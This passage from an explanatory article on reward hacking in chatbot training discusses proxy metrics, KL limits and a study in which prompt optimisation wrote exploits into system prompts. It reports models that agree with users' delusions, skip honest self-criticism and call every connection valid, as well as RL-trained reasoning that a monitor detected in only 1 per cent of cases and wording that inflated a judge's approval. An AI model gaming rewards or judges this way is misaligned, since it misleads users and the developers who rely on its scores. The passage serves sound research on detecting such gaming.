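Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it isn't confined to the original model's likely replies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes strong optimisation as pushing a model into regions that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. A correlation measured on the old replies is then little guide to the new ones. For best-of-n selection, Wahi cites an upper limit on how far the output can move from the original model:

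KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For 20 candidates this is about 2.05. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no such built-in limit.

However, the proxy can overstate the true score more for policies that stay close to the original model than for policies that move further away. In another of Wahi's examples, one set of policies moves up to 0.280 from the original model, and the proxy overstates their true score by at most 0.33. A second set moves no more than 0.013, but the proxy overstates their true score by up to 0.40 because they move towards the one output it scores wrongly. A KL penalty therefore offers little protection against exploits that the original model already produces fairly often, such as "how are you?" under a question reward.

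According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), Skalse and colleagues proved that every non-trivial proxy can be hacked. This needs an exception for proxies that rank all behaviour exactly as the goal does, such as one that adds the same constant to every score. The proof shows only that an exploit exists, and a weak optimiser may never find it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more practical approach and trains a system against a whole set of proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward, so that exploiting one is not enough. The developer still has to know roughly how strong that correlation is.

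### Exploits written into prompts

Exploits are easier to deal with if people can read them. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, using GEPA, a prompt optimiser introduced in *GEPA* (2025). They did not use dialogue counts as rewards, so their results apply to question ratios and turn counts only by analogy.

GEPA keeps a pool of system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. In each round, it picks one prompt and has a model use it on ten tasks. A second, stronger model then revises the prompt based on the tasks, responses and rewards. If the revised prompt gets a higher average reward on the same ten tasks, GEPA tests it on 50 others and adds it to the pool. It picks the next prompt from those that did best on at least one of the 50 tasks, so that a single early success doesn't dominate the search.

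Biddulph and Carroll built three settings, each with a known flaw in the reward. In the first, half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model had to give that answer to earn the reward. In the second, users described delusional ideas, and the model earned its reward by agreeing with users who trusted AI and giving sensible answers to those who were sceptical of it. In the third, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own solution. The grader also read the criticism, so the model could lose points by admitting a weakness.

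The researchers also calculated a true reward to represent what a developer would want. In the first setting, they counted only correct answers, and in the second, they applied the sensible criteria to all users. In the third, they averaged a score for the quality of the chain, judged without the commentary, and a score for whether the model had honestly criticised itself. The table shows both rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the prompts with the highest measured reward.

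| Setting | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with hints (six kinds of hint) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.38 to 0.40 |
| Users with delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 |

The prompts usually described the exploit openly. The word-chain prompt told the model to call every connection valid and never express doubt. All the prompts in the table come from runs in which the researchers asked the stronger model to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. Without that request, GEPA found the exploit much less often in the second and third settings.

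Biddulph and Carroll then had another language model delete only the offending instructions. Measured reward fell, true reward rose and the exploits became less frequent. For word chains, the average true reward rose from 0.392 to 0.492, and the share of responses without honest self-criticism fell from 47.0 to 24.7 per cent. Since self-criticism makes up half of the true reward, the drop in such responses accounts for the whole improvement. The implied quality of the chains changed little, falling from about 0.25 to 0.23.

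For word chains, the editing model needed a specific definition of reward hacking. With only a general definition, the true reward reached just 0.412, because the editing model did not flag an instruction to leave out criticism. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Some edited prompts also kept traces of the exploit, such as advice to use words like "quantum", which led the prompted model to support delusions with pseudoscience.

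Reinforcement learning earned more reward than any prompt in two of the three settings, but its exploits were harder to detect. In the word-chain setting, some models frequently skipped honest self-criticism. Among these, a monitor detected the strategy in 93 per cent of cases when it read prompts from runs that asked for exploits, and in 32 per cent for the only prompt run that led to frequent skipping without asking for exploits. When the monitor read the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning, it detected the strategy in 1 per cent of cases.

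A prompt optimised for question ratio would probably contain an instruction like "end every message with a question", which a developer could delete. The evolved prompts for simulated customers were also explicit about withholding information. Such rules are easy to find in a readable prompt, but someone still has to recognise that they are bad.

### How to test a proposed metric

These results suggest a test in three stages, which a developer can apply to any count before and after using it as a target.

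The developer should begin by writing bad transcripts that score well, like the earlier tutoring conversation about leaves as tiny kitchens. If people who don't know the scores clearly prefer a lower-scoring transcript, the metric needs a further condition, such as crediting only questions that obtain a missing fact. Prompt optimisation can help find flaws in the metric. Biddulph and Carroll propose running it on a flawed reward to expose exploits before anyone trains a model on that reward. Asking openly for exploits makes the search more productive.

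Some of these cases can stay in the test set as canaries, which are items built to reveal a particular failure. A request that already contains every necessary detail is a good canary for a question reward, because it needs no clarifying question. Wahi recommends reporting canaries separately from the main score and treating a failure as a reason to investigate, since an ambiguous item or an unrelated bug can also cause one.

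Next, the developer should test whether adding the metric to a simple baseline improves predictions of the outcome. In a tutoring study, the baseline might be the student's earlier test score and the length of the session. The developer fits one model with the baseline alone and another that also includes question ratio, then compares their predictions for students whose data was not used to fit either model. This may need a lot of data, since reliably detecting a correlation of 0.1 at the usual statistical standards takes nearly 800 conversations.

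The choice of baseline also matters when measuring side effects. In the BlenderBot study, the labels in the earlier table raised the share of information-seeking replies from 32.5 per cent to between 46.0 and 49.0 per cent, but reranking by the model's own probabilities, without labels, raised it to 43.0 per cent. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from how the system generated and reranked replies, so the evidence that rewarding engagement produces questions is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

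Even if a metric predicts an outcome, changing the metric may not change the outcome, so the developer should also randomly assign some conversations to a higher value of the metric. Huang and colleagues did this when they told people how many questions to ask. A small experiment like this is more informative than a large correlation, as long as it covers the range the optimiser is likely to reach.

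In the last stage, after optimisation, the developer checks the result with a measure that the optimiser did not use. Wahi distinguishes new inputs, which can reveal that a system has memorised particular cases, from a new evaluator, which can reveal that it has learned to exploit the old one. A developer needs both new conversations and a new detector. Any test used repeatedly to choose which version to keep also becomes part of the optimisation, so the developer should leave one set of conversations unused until the end.

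This check is worth repeating at several strengths, for example with 4, 20 and 100 candidates. In Wahi's five-output example, the proxy would have passed a test with eight candidates but failed one with 100.

By this standard, Wang and colleagues have better evidence for their preferred tutor than for the version with the directness penalty. The penalty and the leakage test used the same lists of terms, so leakage was an independent check only for the tutor trained without the penalty. Even for that tutor, the same language model, Qwen-turbo, was used to score cognitive depth during training and to judge at the end whether the child had reached the concept.

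### Counts, judges and outcomes

The best argument for a count is that everybody can see what it measures. It is also easy to compute, consistent and unaffected by how fluent the writing is. When a chatbot exploits a count, reading a few transcripts is usually enough to see how. Counts are also useful for enforcing limits, such as one question per message, where the developer doesn't need the number to represent quality.

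A language-model judge can assess qualities that counts don't measure, such as whether a question follows from the user's last answer. Judges tend to be most reliable on narrow questions. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched their own labels more than 90 per cent of the time on questions such as whether a reply was unfriendly, but much less often on which of two replies was better. That model is old, and newer ones do well on harder material. The judges in Biddulph and Carroll's study agreed with human annotators on 88 per cent of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 93 per cent.

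The choice of judge can still affect the result. When Biddulph and Carroll replaced GPT-5 with Claude Opus 5, the verdict changed for 4.2 per cent of prompts, where the strategy is explicit, and for 18.0 per cent of the more ambiguous reasoning texts. Wording can also sway a judge. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the judge's approval of a model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by using vocabulary the judge favoured, although the model was no more precise at identifying defects. Using a panel of judges makes this harder, but they may favour the same phrases.

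Outcome measures, such as a later test or a completed task, have the strongest case as targets because they are closest to the goal. They can also correct users' impressions. In the live trial of customer-service agents in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, users believed their task was complete in 56.0 per cent of chats with one agent and 62.6 per cent with the other. The actual success rates were 29.5 and 36.4 per cent. A developer who relied on users' impressions would have ranked the agents correctly but greatly overestimated both.

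Outcomes, however, are slow and expensive to measure, and the results are noisy. Confirming a difference as small as the one between those two agents would take roughly 730 chats with each, about six times as many as the study had. Direct feedback from users can also be too sparse to train on. In the 2019 experiments, the chatbot trained on users' votes received a total rating of 13.00, compared with 14.71 for the one trained on the question count. The margins of error overlap, but the votes showed no advantage, and Jaques and colleagues attributed this to how rarely people voted. An outcome can also be a poor proxy, as when a student solves a problem by copying a leaked answer.

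Developers can combine counts, judge scores and outcomes. *PEARL* (2026) trains a Socratic tutor on a judge's scores for eight qualities, including accuracy, answer leakage and emotional support, and adds a penalty based on turn count. The judge assesses qualities that a count cannot measure, and the penalty discourages the tutor from prolonging conversations to raise its scores. Both are part of the reward, so neither can serve as an independent check. For that, developers need to measure an outcome on a sample of real conversations large enough to decide whether to release the new version.
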